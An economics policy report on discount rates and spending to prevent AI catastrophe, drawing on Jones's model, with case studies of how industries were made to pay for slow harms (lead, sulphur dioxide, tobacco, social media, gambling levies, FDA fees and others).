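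A company that discounts at 15% a year counts a $1 million bill as $247,000 if it is due in ten years and $920 if it is due in fifty. A government that uses 3% gives the ten-year harm about three times as much weight as the company does, and the fifty-year harm about 250 times as much. Stern and Nordhaus differed by a factor of only seven in the weight they gave a harm fifty years away. The choice between their rates matters a good deal for public policy, but even Nordhaus's rate gives such a harm about 75 times as much weight as the company does.

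This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because the 15% includes inflation and the public rates don't. At Poterba and Summers's 12.2%, the bill due in 50 years counts for about $3,200. Shareholders might also look further ahead than managers, in which case a large future bill should reduce the share price today. But even if they used 7.5%, half the hurdle rate, the bill would count for about $27,000, an eighth of its weight at 3%.

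Delay is one of the factors in a company's internalised share, the part of a harm's cost that it expects to pay. It can cancel the effect of all the others. Suppose courts were certain to trace a $100 million harm to the company and make it pay in full. Under the earlier safeguards formula, with a hurdle rate of 15% and a public rate of 3%, the best spending today would be:

| | Harm in 10 years | Harm in 50 years |
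|---|---|---|
| For society | $7.6 million | $3.8 million |
| For the company | $4 million | Nothing |

Better evidence and stricter courts could therefore do a lot to prevent harms that take a few years to appear. But the company would spend nothing to prevent a harm that takes half a century, even under perfect liability.

### How much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe

The longtermist case for preventing human extinction counts people not yet born, which makes the discount rate seem crucial. In his main calculation, Jones, an economist at Stanford University, instead asks how much of its income a society should spend on reducing the risk from AI if it cares only about people already alive.

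In his model, a catastrophe may kill everyone at the end of a period, which lasts ten years in the main version. Until then, people spend a fraction *x* of their income on safety and consume the rest. The risk is

*p*(*x*) = *p*₀ × (1 − *φ* + *φ*e^(−*ax*)).

Here *p*₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, *φ* is the part of it that money could remove, and *a* measures how effective the money is. People choose *x* to maximise

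*u*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *p*(*x*)) × *βV*,

where *u* is the benefit of consumption now, *V* is the value of the rest of their lives and *β* discounts that value for the wait. They should keep adding to safety until the consumption they give up is worth as much as the extra chance of survival it buys.

Jones sets the risk, *p*₀, at 1% and assumes that spending could remove half of it. Spending a whole year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of that removable part, or a quarter of the total risk. He values a statistical life at $10 million, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year.

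A rough calculation shows why the answer is so large. After ten years, a 40-year-old has 30 years left to live instead of 40, so Jones reduces the $10 million to $7.5 million. With a little discounting, that is about 120 years' worth of consumption. Avoiding a 1% chance of losing it is worth 1.2 years' consumption, or 0.6 years' if only half the risk is removable. The exact solution is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years. That would be over $4 trillion a year for the United States, and it would reduce the risk only from 1% to 0.67%.

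| Change to the main version | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% |
| Catastrophe would come in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Catastrophe would come in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

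Jones then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, including a risk anywhere from 0 to 2%. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third. For the United States, 1% of GDP is roughly 30 times what Anthropic spent on all its research and development in the first half of 2026.

The zeros come from cases in which the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. If *p*₀ were 0.1% instead of 1%, all else equal, people should spend nothing. The effectiveness of spending is the weakest input, because nobody has measured how much an extra billion dollars of safety research lowers the chance of extinction. Jones tries a wide range of values, but they are still guesses. His comparison with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when faced with a 0.3% risk of death, shows that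 people will make large sacrifices to stay alive, though he acknowledges that few people think 4% was the ideal amount.

The discount rate has much less influence on the result. Jones uses about 1% a year. Re-solving his equation with 3% gives 13.6% of GDP, and Nordhaus's 5.5% still gives 11.1%. The rate applies mainly to a ten-year wait, and the $10 million already reflects how people weigh their own later years. Only something like a hurdle rate changes the result substantially, with 15% lowering it to 1.6% of GDP.

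### Fast growth and short timelines

A catastrophe that might come sooner leaves less time to spend money on preventing it. In Jones's model, people with five years to act should spend slightly more each year than people with ten, but much less in total. With 20 years, they can spread the effort out, spending a smaller share each year but more in total. Short timelines also narrow the gap between how much companies and the public discount future harm. Even at a 15% annual discount rate, a bill due in five years counts for about half its full amount. If a lab itself expects a catastrophe within five years, the limit on what it could pay therefore explains its neglect better than the delay does.

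If AI drove growth to 10% a year, the Ramsey rate would rise to 13% (with *δ* at 0.5% and *η* at 1.25), close to a company's hurdle rate. A loss of $1 million in ten years would then count for only about $295,000, because the people who suffered it would be so much richer. This reasoning fits small losses of money but not extinction, which would deprive people of the riches as well. In Jones's model, a better future makes survival more valuable and justifies more spending on safety. His main version leaves this benefit out, so in that respect it is cautious.

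The prospect of a better future can also justify taking more risk. In slides, Jones (2025) summarised what standard economics implies about whether to develop AI if it would bring 10% growth but might kill everyone. If extra consumption loses its value slowly (*η* = 1), people should accept a 33% risk. With *η* at 2 or 3, they should accept 2% at most, because extra consumption adds little to an already comfortable life. But if AI also halved death rates, even people with an *η* of 3 should accept about 25%, since it makes no difference to them whether cancer or AI kills them. His spending calculation leaves out this choice because it assumes that someone will develop AI anyway.

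Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, assume that AI raises growth to 30% a year and discount wellbeing at 3%, a much higher *δ* than Stern's or Nordhaus's. Even with a low risk of catastrophe, they find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, for ever, to avoid it. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But their figure is the most society should pay to be certain of a good outcome, and no available spending can guarantee one. It is therefore not directly comparable with Jones's 15.8%, which pays for a one-third reduction in a 1% risk.

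### Why diffuse harms need a different calculation

Jones's model would not be useful for loss of skill, because it multiplies a probability of death by the value of a statistical life. It also assumes the harm happens on a single date, whereas a profession loses its skills gradually.

Discounting also matters more when a harm is spread over decades. Suppose, using invented figures, that loss of skill will cost $1 billion a year for 40 years, starting 11 years from now. At the 1% rate that Jones uses, the harm counts for about $30 billion today. At 5.5% it counts for $9 billion, and at a 15% hurdle rate for $1.6 billion. Raising the rate from 1% to 5.5% cuts the harm's present value by two-thirds, but cuts Jones's recommended spending by less than a third. The ethical dispute over *δ*, which Jones can largely avoid, also applies here, because many of the people affected might not have been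 born when developers chose their safeguards.

Using the Ramsey rate unadjusted could understate such a harm. The rule assumes that richer people miss a lost dollar less, but they may value clear thinking or reliable news more. Freeman and Groom recommend adjusting the price of the harm and leaving the discount rate alone. For the benefits people get from nature, their default is a price that rises as fast as income. If the same were true of a skill, and incomes grew by 1.5% a year, a loss that people would value at $1 million today would be valued at $2.1 million in 50 years. At a 3% discount rate, it would count for $480,000 now, about twice the unadjusted figure. Nobody has shown that people's valuation of skills rises this way, although Freeman and Groom recommend that the Treasury develop evidence for other goods and track human capital, the stock of people's knowledge and abilities.

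They also advise against relying on discounting when a loss may be irreversible. An agency can instead estimate the value of keeping a choice open until it knows more. This approach could suit a profession in which the last people who trained without AI are about to retire. If they teach their successors now, the profession can decide later how much to rely on AI, but once they retire it may have nobody to learn from.

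## What has made companies pay for slow or widespread harms in other industries?

Putting a fair value on a slow harm doesn't make a company pay for it. Governments and courts have tried to make polluters, tobacco companies and, most recently, social media platforms pay for such harms, with mixed results.

A remedy worked if harm fell, or prevention rose, more than it would have without the remedy. A large payment does not show this, because a company can pay, raise its prices and carry on as before. A fall in harm does not show it either without a comparison. In a hypothetical case where deaths fall by 30% after a state passes a law but by 25% in neighbouring states without one, the law probably explains only five percentage points of the fall. Many well-known remedies covered the whole country at once, so good comparisons are scarce.

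### Lead in petrol

US refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s because it was a cheap way to stop engines knocking. Some public-health scientists objected at the time. Lead lowers children's intelligence and raises adults' blood pressure, but nobody could have traced one child's poor test scores to one refinery.

Two federal rules reduced the lead in petrol. Lead ruins catalytic converters, which most cars had from the 1975 model year onwards, so the government made petrol stations sell unleaded petrol. The EPA also limited the lead in each gallon of leaded petrol, to 1.1 grams in 1982, 0.5 grams in July 1985 and 0.1 grams in January 1986. From 1982 to 1987, refineries could trade their allowances. If a refinery made a million gallons with 0.9 grams of lead in each when the limit was 1.1, it could sell the unused 200,000 grams to a refinery that was finding it harder to cut lead.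 A ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles followed in 1996.

Joseph Annest and colleagues found that Americans' average blood lead fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely tracking the amount of lead sold in petrol. By about 1990 it had fallen by 78%. Removing lead from petrol didn't cause the whole decline, because manufacturers had also stopped sealing food cans with lead solder. The early part of the decline came from a rule meant to protect catalytic converters. But blood lead also fell in other countries as they removed lead from petrol, so another cause is unlikely to explain most of the change.

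The limits on lead in gasoline did more than trading to reduce the harm, but trading made them cheaper to meet. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) estimated that letting refineries trade allowances or save them for later cut costs by hundreds of millions of dollars compared with similar rules that allowed neither. Saving allowances also brought lead down sooner. *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption* (Kerr and Newell, 2001) used refinery records from 1971 to 1995 and found that trading led to more efficient decisions about which refineries adopted new technology.

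The rules also survived a change of government. In August 1981 the Reagan administration announced a review that was widely expected to relax the limits, but the EPA tightened them instead. Loeb recounts in *Leading the Charge* that many refiners who had fought lead regulation since the 1920s came to oppose weakening it. One likely reason is that companies that had already paid for new equipment didn't want their competitors to avoid the expense.

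The last large cut in the lead allowed in gasoline had unusually strong economic support. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985), an EPA analysis, estimated benefits of about $7.8 billion for 1986 and a cost to refiners of about $0.6 billion. Most of the benefits came from lower blood pressure, for which the evidence was the newest and most disputed. Excluding blood pressure, the benefits were still about three times the cost. The cut depended on officials being able to measure lead at a few hundred refineries, and refiners already knew other ways to stop engines knocking.

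### Sulphur dioxide from power stations

Coal-fired power stations emit sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain and forms fine particles that people breathe hundreds of miles away. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 capped total emissions from power stations at roughly half their 1980 level. The government gave each station allowances to emit a set number of tons, and stations could buy and sell them. If one station could remove a ton for $200 and another for $600, both would gain if the first removed an extra ton and sold its spare allowance to the second for, say, $400.

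Under this system a company pays for every extra ton, either by buying an allowance or by giving up the chance to sell one. Nobody has to find a person with damaged lungs or prove which chimney was responsible. The system needs reliable measurement, so the law required power stations to monitor their chimneys continuously and fined them automatically for tons not covered by an allowance.

Sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, while the electricity they generated from coal rose by 25%. In *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) judge that the system performed well, but they attribute much of its low cost to the earlier deregulation of railways, which had made it cheaper to carry low-sulphur coal from Wyoming to power stations in the Midwest. Some stations would have switched to this coal without any cap, so the law cannot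 have caused the whole fall in emissions.

Another dispute is over whether trading itself helped. In a 2018 paper, Ron Chan and colleagues compared actual emissions in 2002 with an estimate of emissions if each power station had stayed within its own allowances. They estimated that trading had increased the damage to health by over $2 billion a year, because it moved emissions towards places where more people would breathe them. Compared with a uniform limit on emissions, they estimated that trading saved only about $200 million a year. A station needs the same allowance to emit a ton of sulphur dioxide wherever it is, but that ton does more harm upwind of a large city.

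Congress designed the system to protect lakes and forests. It required a cut of roughly 10 million tons a year, although calculations at the time suggested that even lakes and forests needed a cut of 14 million or more. Most of the benefits turned out to be to human health, which Schmalensee and Stavins call doing "the right thing for the wrong reason". They also recount how the market collapsed after court decisions and new regulations. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled against a plan to tighten the cap through more trading, because the plan didn't ensure that each state would stop polluting its downwind neighbours. The rules that followed restricted trading between states, and allowances that had sold for about $1,600 a ton in late 2005 were almost worthless by 2012. Emissions kept falling because of other rules and cheap natural gas, but companies lost money if they had cut early to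 sell allowances later.

### Damage from oil spills

An oil spill is less diffuse than lead or sulphur dioxide because it has a date and usually a known source, but much of what it destroys has no owner and no market price. After the Exxon Valdez disaster, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 made ship owners pay for cleaning up a spill and restoring the wildlife and habitats it damaged. Public agencies make the claim as trustees for nature. *30 Years of the Oil Pollution Act*, by the US ocean agency NOAA, describes how they have often reached settlements with polluters since 1990. Under rules from 1996, trustees can usually base a claim on the cost of restoration, such as rebuilding a marsh, without using a survey to value the loss.

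The Act also required tankers in US waters to have double hulls by 2015, so any fall in spills could be due to stronger ships or to fear of liability. Homan and Steiner (2008), in *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills*, tried to separate the two effects statistically and found that both greater liability and double hulls significantly reduced the number of spills.

Their result is good evidence that the Act helped, but shipping was already becoming safer. According to the tanker owners' pollution federation ITOPF, large spills worldwide fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about 9 in the 1980s, before the Act existed. Liability didn't prevent the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, for which BP agreed to pay up to $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources.

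The remedy works only if the ship owner can pay, so the Act makes owners prove that they can pay up to a limit. The original limit for large tankers was $1,200 per gross ton, a measure of a ship's size, or about $114 million for a ship the size of the Exxon Valdez. Exxon spent about $2 billion on the clean-up. The limit does not apply if the owner was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule, so a rich company still has reason to worry about the full cost, but a small company whose only large asset is the ship has much less reason to.

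### Publishing emissions

In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Two years later, Congress required US factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release every year. The EPA publishes the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory. The rule sets no limit on emissions and charges nothing for them, so a company pays only if investors, neighbours or customers react to the figures.

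Investors reacted at first. James Hamilton found in 1995 that companies in the US Toxics Release Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose shares fell most then cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Factories reported releasing about half as much in 1999 as in 1988, counting the same chemicals in both years.

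But factories usually estimate their own releases, and some of the largest early reductions came from reclassifying waste as recycling. In 2006, Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with air monitor readings and found that large reported cuts did not always appear in the readings. Stricter air pollution law in the 1990s also forced some of the real cuts. Every large factory in the covered industries had to start reporting in the same year, so there was no similar group of non-reporting factories to compare them with.

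Drinking water provides a better test of whether disclosure works. From 1998, US federal law made water suppliers report their contaminants to customers every year, but only larger suppliers had to mail the report to each household. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead compared Massachusetts suppliers above and below the size threshold. In 2008 they estimated that mailing the reports had cut violations of water standards by 30–44%. Disclosure can therefore increase prevention, at least when the figures are reliable and reach people who can complain.

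### The tobacco settlement

In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Smokers began suing tobacco companies soon afterwards, but for four decades the companies paid them almost nothing. The companies argued that something else might have caused a particular smoker's cancer and that the smoker had chosen to smoke.

Mississippi avoided both arguments in 1994 by suing for its own costs, on the ground that its taxpayers had paid to treat sick smokers and had not chosen to smoke. It did not need to prove that cigarettes had caused any particular smoker's cancer, because it could estimate from statistics how much smoking had added to its medical spending. Other states followed, and the largest tobacco companies settled in 1998, 48 years after Doll and Hill's study. They agreed to pay more than $200 billion and accepted a ban on outdoor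 advertising and limits on sponsorship (Shahid, 2026, *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*).

States spent little of their tobacco settlement money on preventing smoking. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that between 2000 and 2005 they allocated 3.5% of it to tobacco control and 22.9% to covering budget shortfalls. Some states had also borrowed against future payments, which left less for later years.

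Smoking still fell. Settlement payments depend on how many cigarettes a company sells, so they work much like a tax, and the leading companies raised their prices by 45 cents a pack almost immediately. Smokers therefore paid much of the bill, but higher prices also discourage smoking, especially among teenagers. The share of high-school students who smoked fell from 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003. States were also raising cigarette taxes at the time, so the settlement explains only part of the decline.

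The small sum that went to prevention seems to have been well spent. The settlement paid for a national advertising campaign called "truth", which people saw much more often in some parts of the country than in others. By comparing these areas, Matthew Farrelly and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the campaign accounted for about 22% of the fall in teenage smoking between 1999 and 2002. If states had put more of their money into campaigns like this, the settlement would probably have prevented more harm at no extra cost to the companies.

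### The social media trials of 2026

Lawsuits over social media have moved faster. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million as punishment, and both companies appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay to avoid platforms' legal protection for users' posts.

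A New Mexico jury imposed a much larger penalty on Meta without putting a price on any individual's injury. It found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and set the penalty at $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total. In August the judge also ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, a harm to the whole community, and ordered it to pay another $567 million. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports that $420 million of this goes to treatment and $33 million, about 6%, to prevention and awareness. That is a larger share than tobacco control received, but most of the fund still pays for harm that has already happened. Meta said it would appeal.

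Later that month, in the second week of a trial in Oakland, Meta settled with the attorneys general of most other states for up to $17.1 billion without admitting wrongdoing. A federal judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta* (2026) calls it one of the largest state consumer protection settlements ever, apart from those with tobacco companies.

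The settlement is a smaller burden on Meta than its total suggests. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that Meta will pay over ten years and that its 2025 revenue was $201 billion. In equal instalments, the full amount would cost less than 1% of that revenue each year. A company that discounted future payments at 15% a year would value the full amount at about $8.6 billion today.

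The changes to Meta's products may matter more. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) also lists an independent auditor and an end to visible "like" counts for teenagers. As with tobacco, politicians will have a large say in how the money is spent. California has earmarked much of its share for preventing or treating harm to young people, but the legislature and governor will make the final decision.

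The settlement also tries to address competition, since teenagers may move to other platforms if only one limits their time. About $5 billion of the payment therefore depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar duties and comparable payments (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). If those companies accept, Meta will also cut its default limit to one hour. On the day of the settlement, Meta publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to join. TikTok has since agreed to time limits in Alabama, according to Shahid.

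Critics doubt the changes will be enough. Shahid points out that teenagers or their parents still have to turn off autoplay and the personalised feed, and most people keep default settings. The head of Instagram testified that the company had struggled to get teenagers to use its "Take a Break" feature. The auditor's reports will probably be confidential, so the public may not find out whether teenagers are any better off. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta child safety leader quoted by Bansal and Hendrix, wants someone independent to measure the harm young people experience.

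It is too early to say whether these cases reduced harm. New Mexico and Florida did not join the settlement, so researchers could compare teenagers there with those in other states if Meta treats them differently. New Mexico's judge ordered a limit of 90 hours a month, about 50% more than two hours a day, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026).

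The prospect of a trial seems to make companies pay sooner. Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026) reported that Meta, YouTube, Snap and TikTok all settled a Kentucky school district's claim before its June trial. In the autumn, all four also settled with two teenagers in Los Angeles on confidential terms. A child safety advocate quoted in Bansal's *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (2026) thought Snap feared what its internal documents would reveal. If so, the threat of publicity raises what companies expect to pay for a harm. But a confidential settlement also keeps researchers from seeing documents that would help them understand the harm.

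### Clean-up bonds that were too small

Mines and oil wells can leak for decades after they stop earning money, and the company responsible may no longer exist by then. US regulators therefore require many operators to post a bond, a sum that the government keeps if the operator leaves without cleaning up. In principle this solves the judgment-proof problem, because the money is set aside before the company can go bankrupt.

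The government set minimum bonds for wells on federal land in the 1950s and 1960s and left them unchanged for more than half a century. An operator could cover all its wells in the country with one bond of $150,000. In 2019 the GAO calculated that bonds averaged $2,122 a well, while closing a well and restoring the site cost about $20,000 to $145,000. Even at the lowest cost, an operator that walked away would save almost $18,000 a well. Congress set aside $4.7 billion in 2021, mostly to help states close wells that had no solvent owner. In 2024 the Bureau of Land Management raised the minimum bond for a single lease from $10,000 to $150,000.

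Coal regulators made a similar mistake when they let large companies "self-bond", or promise to pay without setting money aside. A company qualified if its finances looked sound. Three of the largest, Alpha, Arch and Peabody, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. They kept operating and mostly replaced their promises with proper bonds, but the episode showed that a self-bond is worth least when the company is failing, which is when the government is most likely to need the money.

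Bonds can work when they cost operators enough to matter. Texas began requiring bonds from all its oil and gas producers in the early 2000s. Judson Boomhower found in a 2019 study that about 6% of producers left the market almost immediately, mainly small companies that tended to have poor environmental records. Groundwater contamination and other environmental problems then fell sharply. Federal officials had undermined their own bond requirement by setting the amount too low.

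### Cyber insurance

Many economists and officials hoped that cyber insurance would lead companies to improve their computer security in order to earn lower premiums, but there was little sign of this for most of the market's first two decades. In a 2019 study of policies that insurers had filed with US state regulators, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues found that insurers asked applicants more about how much sensitive data they held than about how they protected it, and that some based prices on little more than a company's size and industry. Jamie MacColl and colleagues at the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute, concluded in 2021 that cyber insurance had not yet lived up to expectations as an incentive for better security.

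Cyber insurers had trouble telling which safeguards worked. A fire insurer can use a century of records to estimate how much a sprinkler reduces losses, but hackers change their methods as soon as a defence becomes common, and companies often hide the details of a breach. Insurers were also competing in a profitable new market, where an insurer that asked for an expensive security upgrade could lose the sale to one that didn't.

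This changed somewhat after 2020, when ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, caused heavy losses. Insurers raised their prices and began to refuse customers who did not use basic protections such as a second login step, which probably increased prevention. But insurers acted only once they were losing money on claims that arrived within months, and they would get no such warning of a harm that took ten years to appear.

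### The conditions for success

The table compares the cases using judgements about four conditions: whether officials could measure the emission or activity that caused the harm, whether they knew its source, whether companies had a practical substitute or safeguard, and whether someone could pay.

| Case | Measurable emission | Known source | Available substitute | Solvent payer | Did it work? |
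|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sulphur dioxide | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though trading's own effect is disputed |
| Oil spills | Yes | Usually | Yes | Up to a limit | Probably |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Partly, self-reported | Yes | Often | Not needed | Partly |
| Tobacco settlement | Yes, cigarettes sold | The industry, yes | Partly | Yes | Partly, after decades |
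| Social media cases | Time spent, yes; harm, partly | Partly | Yes, in design | Yes | Too early to say |
| Clean-up bonds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often not | Not at the old amounts |
| Cyber insurance | Hardly | Often not | Yes | Mostly | Little before 2020 |

Only leaded petrol and sulphur dioxide clearly met all four conditions, and they had the strongest results. The old clean-up bonds failed mainly because there was no solvent payer, which is the easiest of the four problems to fix, as Texas showed. Cyber insurers had customers who could pay and safeguards to recommend, but they couldn't measure how much risk a company was creating.

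Regulators limited the lead and sulphur dioxide they could measure at the refinery or the chimney, and relied on research showing that lower amounts would mean less illness. They did not need to connect any victim to any company. The states that sued tobacco companies also used statistics in place of individual proof, but only after the damage was done. Regulators can set such limits only if scientists have already identified what to measure. Scientists had done so for lead by the 1970s, but the parties to the Meta settlement limited hours of use without comparable evidence of how much harm an hour does.

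## How have other industries paid for shared prevention and research?

No single company had much reason to fund the research behind the limits on lead, because that research was a public good. A company also has little reason to pay on its own for treating people whose harm nobody can trace to it, or for a warning system that serves a whole industry. Several industries have found ways to share these costs. Their arrangements differ mainly in whether companies have to pay and in who decides how the money is spent.

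### Britain's gambling levy

Gambling can lead to debt, family breakdown and suicide, and someone in trouble has often used several bookmakers. For years, British gambling companies had to give money to research, education or treatment as a condition of their licences, but they could choose how much. The Advisory Board for Safer Gambling's *Advice to the Gambling Commission on a statutory levy* gives the target as £10 million a year, or 0.1% of what the industry kept after paying out winnings. The main charity, GambleAware, raised £9.6 million in 2018/19. The following year, ten companies gave 63% of the money, while the median donation was £250 and some companies gave £10. The board called this free riding. In 2017, fewer than 3% of an estimated 340,000 high-risk problem gamblers received treatment.

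After meetings with the minister responsible in 2019, five large operators promised to raise their donations in steps to 1% of revenue after winnings. Total funding grew from about £10 million in 2019 to about £50 million in 2023, according to the UK government's *Consultation on the structure, distribution and governance of the statutory levy*. The four largest operators gave 92% of the £46.5 million that GambleAware received in 2022/23. A few big companies will therefore pay for a shared good, at least when a government is considering forcing them to.

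Gambling companies kept control of where their donations went. In 2020 the industry's trade body gave GambleAware £100 million that it had promised to a committee, which got £100,000 instead. Critics thought a desire not to upset its funders compromised GambleAware's research, according to Vixio's *GambleAware's Demise Stokes Fears Over Future Of UK Research, Treatment*, though the charity defended its independence. In 2022 NHS England stopped accepting GambleAware's £1.2 million a year for specialist clinics because the industry gave the money voluntarily.

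Since April 2025 nearly all licensed operators have had to pay a levy. The UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* sets out the main rates, as a share of the previous year's revenue after winnings:

| Type of business | Rate |
|---|---|
| Online operators and software suppliers | 1.1% |
| Casinos and betting shops | 0.5% |
| Bingo halls, adult arcades and racecourse bookmakers | 0.2% |
| Family arcades and pool betting | 0.1% |

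Half of the levy goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. Public bodies decide how to spend it: mainly the health service for treatment, the health department's Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID) for prevention in England, and the national research funder, UKRI, for research. The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, more than twice what the voluntary system raised in 2023. About 83% came from online and other remote operators, according to *Gambling*, a minister's answer to Parliament (Murray, 2025).

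The levy ended most free riding, but it gives companies little reason to make gambling safer. An online operator that gave up £1 million of revenue from addicted customers would save only £11,000 in levy. Any reduction in harm will have to come mainly from how the public bodies spend the money.

Their first year was difficult. OHID awarded £25.4 million in its first round of prevention grants (SBC News, 2026), and by November its list had grown to 40 groups (Tupikova, *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund*, 2026). GambleAware closed at the end of March 2026. Its chief executive warned MPs that nobody was leading the new system or had published a national strategy, and that high-risk patients could fall between services (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from Anna Hargrave, Chief Executive, GambleAware*, 2026). GambleAware was not neutral, because it was losing its own role,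 but the government also expected gaps and offered three months of funding to charities that had lost out in the change. An opinion piece in LabourList, *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026), complained that decisions were still not transparent. It is too early to know whether the levy has reduced harm, and the government plans its first formal review by 2030.

A compulsory levy also makes it easier to know how much companies have paid. *EGBA Cuts Members' Reported Harm Funding by More Than Half* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in November 2026 EGBA, a European trade body, cut its figure for its members' 2024 spending on research, education and treatment from €148.9 million to €64.8 million.

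### Fees for reviewing new drugs

Drug companies pay much of the cost of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether they can sell their products. The FDA used to rely on taxes and had too few reviewers. In 1992 Congress let it charge companies fees to hire more, and in return the agency agreed to meet deadlines. Approval times for new kinds of drug fell by 52% from 33.6 months in 1979–1986, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Quicker FDA drug approval leads to increased drug withdrawals*.

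Companies accepted the fees because delay cost them more. The fee for an application with clinical data is about $4.6 million for the 2027 financial year, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. A hypothetical drug that brings in $365 million a year earns $1 million a day, so the fee is worth paying if it brings approval five days sooner. The fees therefore pay for a service companies want, as well as for protecting the public from dangerous drugs.

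At first, the agency could spend the fees only on reviewing drugs before approval. In 2002, Congress began to let it use them to monitor drugs already on sale, and in 2007 Congress removed the remaining limits. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) found that the share of funds available for the agency's other work had shrunk. Reviewers also had more work and less training, and more of them were leaving.

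The companies' main influence comes from negotiation. The fee law expires every five years, and the agency discusses its goals and finances with the industry before Congress votes on a renewal. In the latest round, the industry appeared to have turned a proposed $10 million penalty for holding a drug's first human trials abroad into a $2 million discount for holding them in the United States, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). The agency consulted patient and consumer groups separately, and told them in a half-hour online meeting in May 2026 that its negotiations with the industry were over, according to the meeting's minutes (FDA, 2026). The public could still comment before the proposal went to Congress. Congress can change the deal, but if it lets the law lapse, the agency loses the money that pays many of its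 reviewers.

Researchers disagree about whether faster reviews made drugs less safe. Pharma Manufacturing reported on one study which found that 26.7% of drugs approved after the fee law later received the agency's strongest warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 21.2% of earlier drugs. But the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development found little change in withdrawals. Companies withdrew 7 of 217 drugs approved in the 1980s (3.2%) and 11 of 311 approved in the 1990s (3.5%), according to Pharmaceutical Executive.

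The two results are compatible, because most drugs that receive a strong warning stay on sale. The Tufts count also came in the mid-2000s, when many of the newer drugs had been available for less than ten years, and half of all such warnings come after 12 years or more. But the drugs may also have changed. *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (Grabowski, 2008) found more serious adverse events among more novel drugs, so a difference between two periods could be due to more novel drugs rather than faster reviews.

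A better test compares drugs from the same period. Drugs that the agency approved just before a deadline went on to have more safety problems than those it approved at other times, which suggests that deadlines led reviewers to settle some doubts too quickly. The agency disputed some of the data behind this finding.

Faster reviews brought useful drugs to patients sooner, even if they also let more dangerous ones through. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the fee law had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life through earlier access, while drugs that companies later withdrew had caused the loss of at most 56,000. That upper limit leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale. The fees clearly sped up reviews and probably did more good than harm, but the agency might have done better with the same money and looser deadlines.

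### The fund that helped to save the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer and cataracts. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase CFCs out, but developing countries were reluctant to pay for a problem that richer countries had mostly caused. The Multilateral Fund, set up in 1991, pays the extra cost of switching. If a factory would need $3 million to make refrigerators with CFCs and $4 million to make them without, the fund can cover the $1 million difference. (The figures are invented.)

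Richer countries' governments pay into the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, so most of the money comes from taxpayers, not from the companies that made CFCs. A committee with seven members from richer countries and seven from developing ones decides how to spend it. If they can't agree, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes most members of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can control the spending alone.

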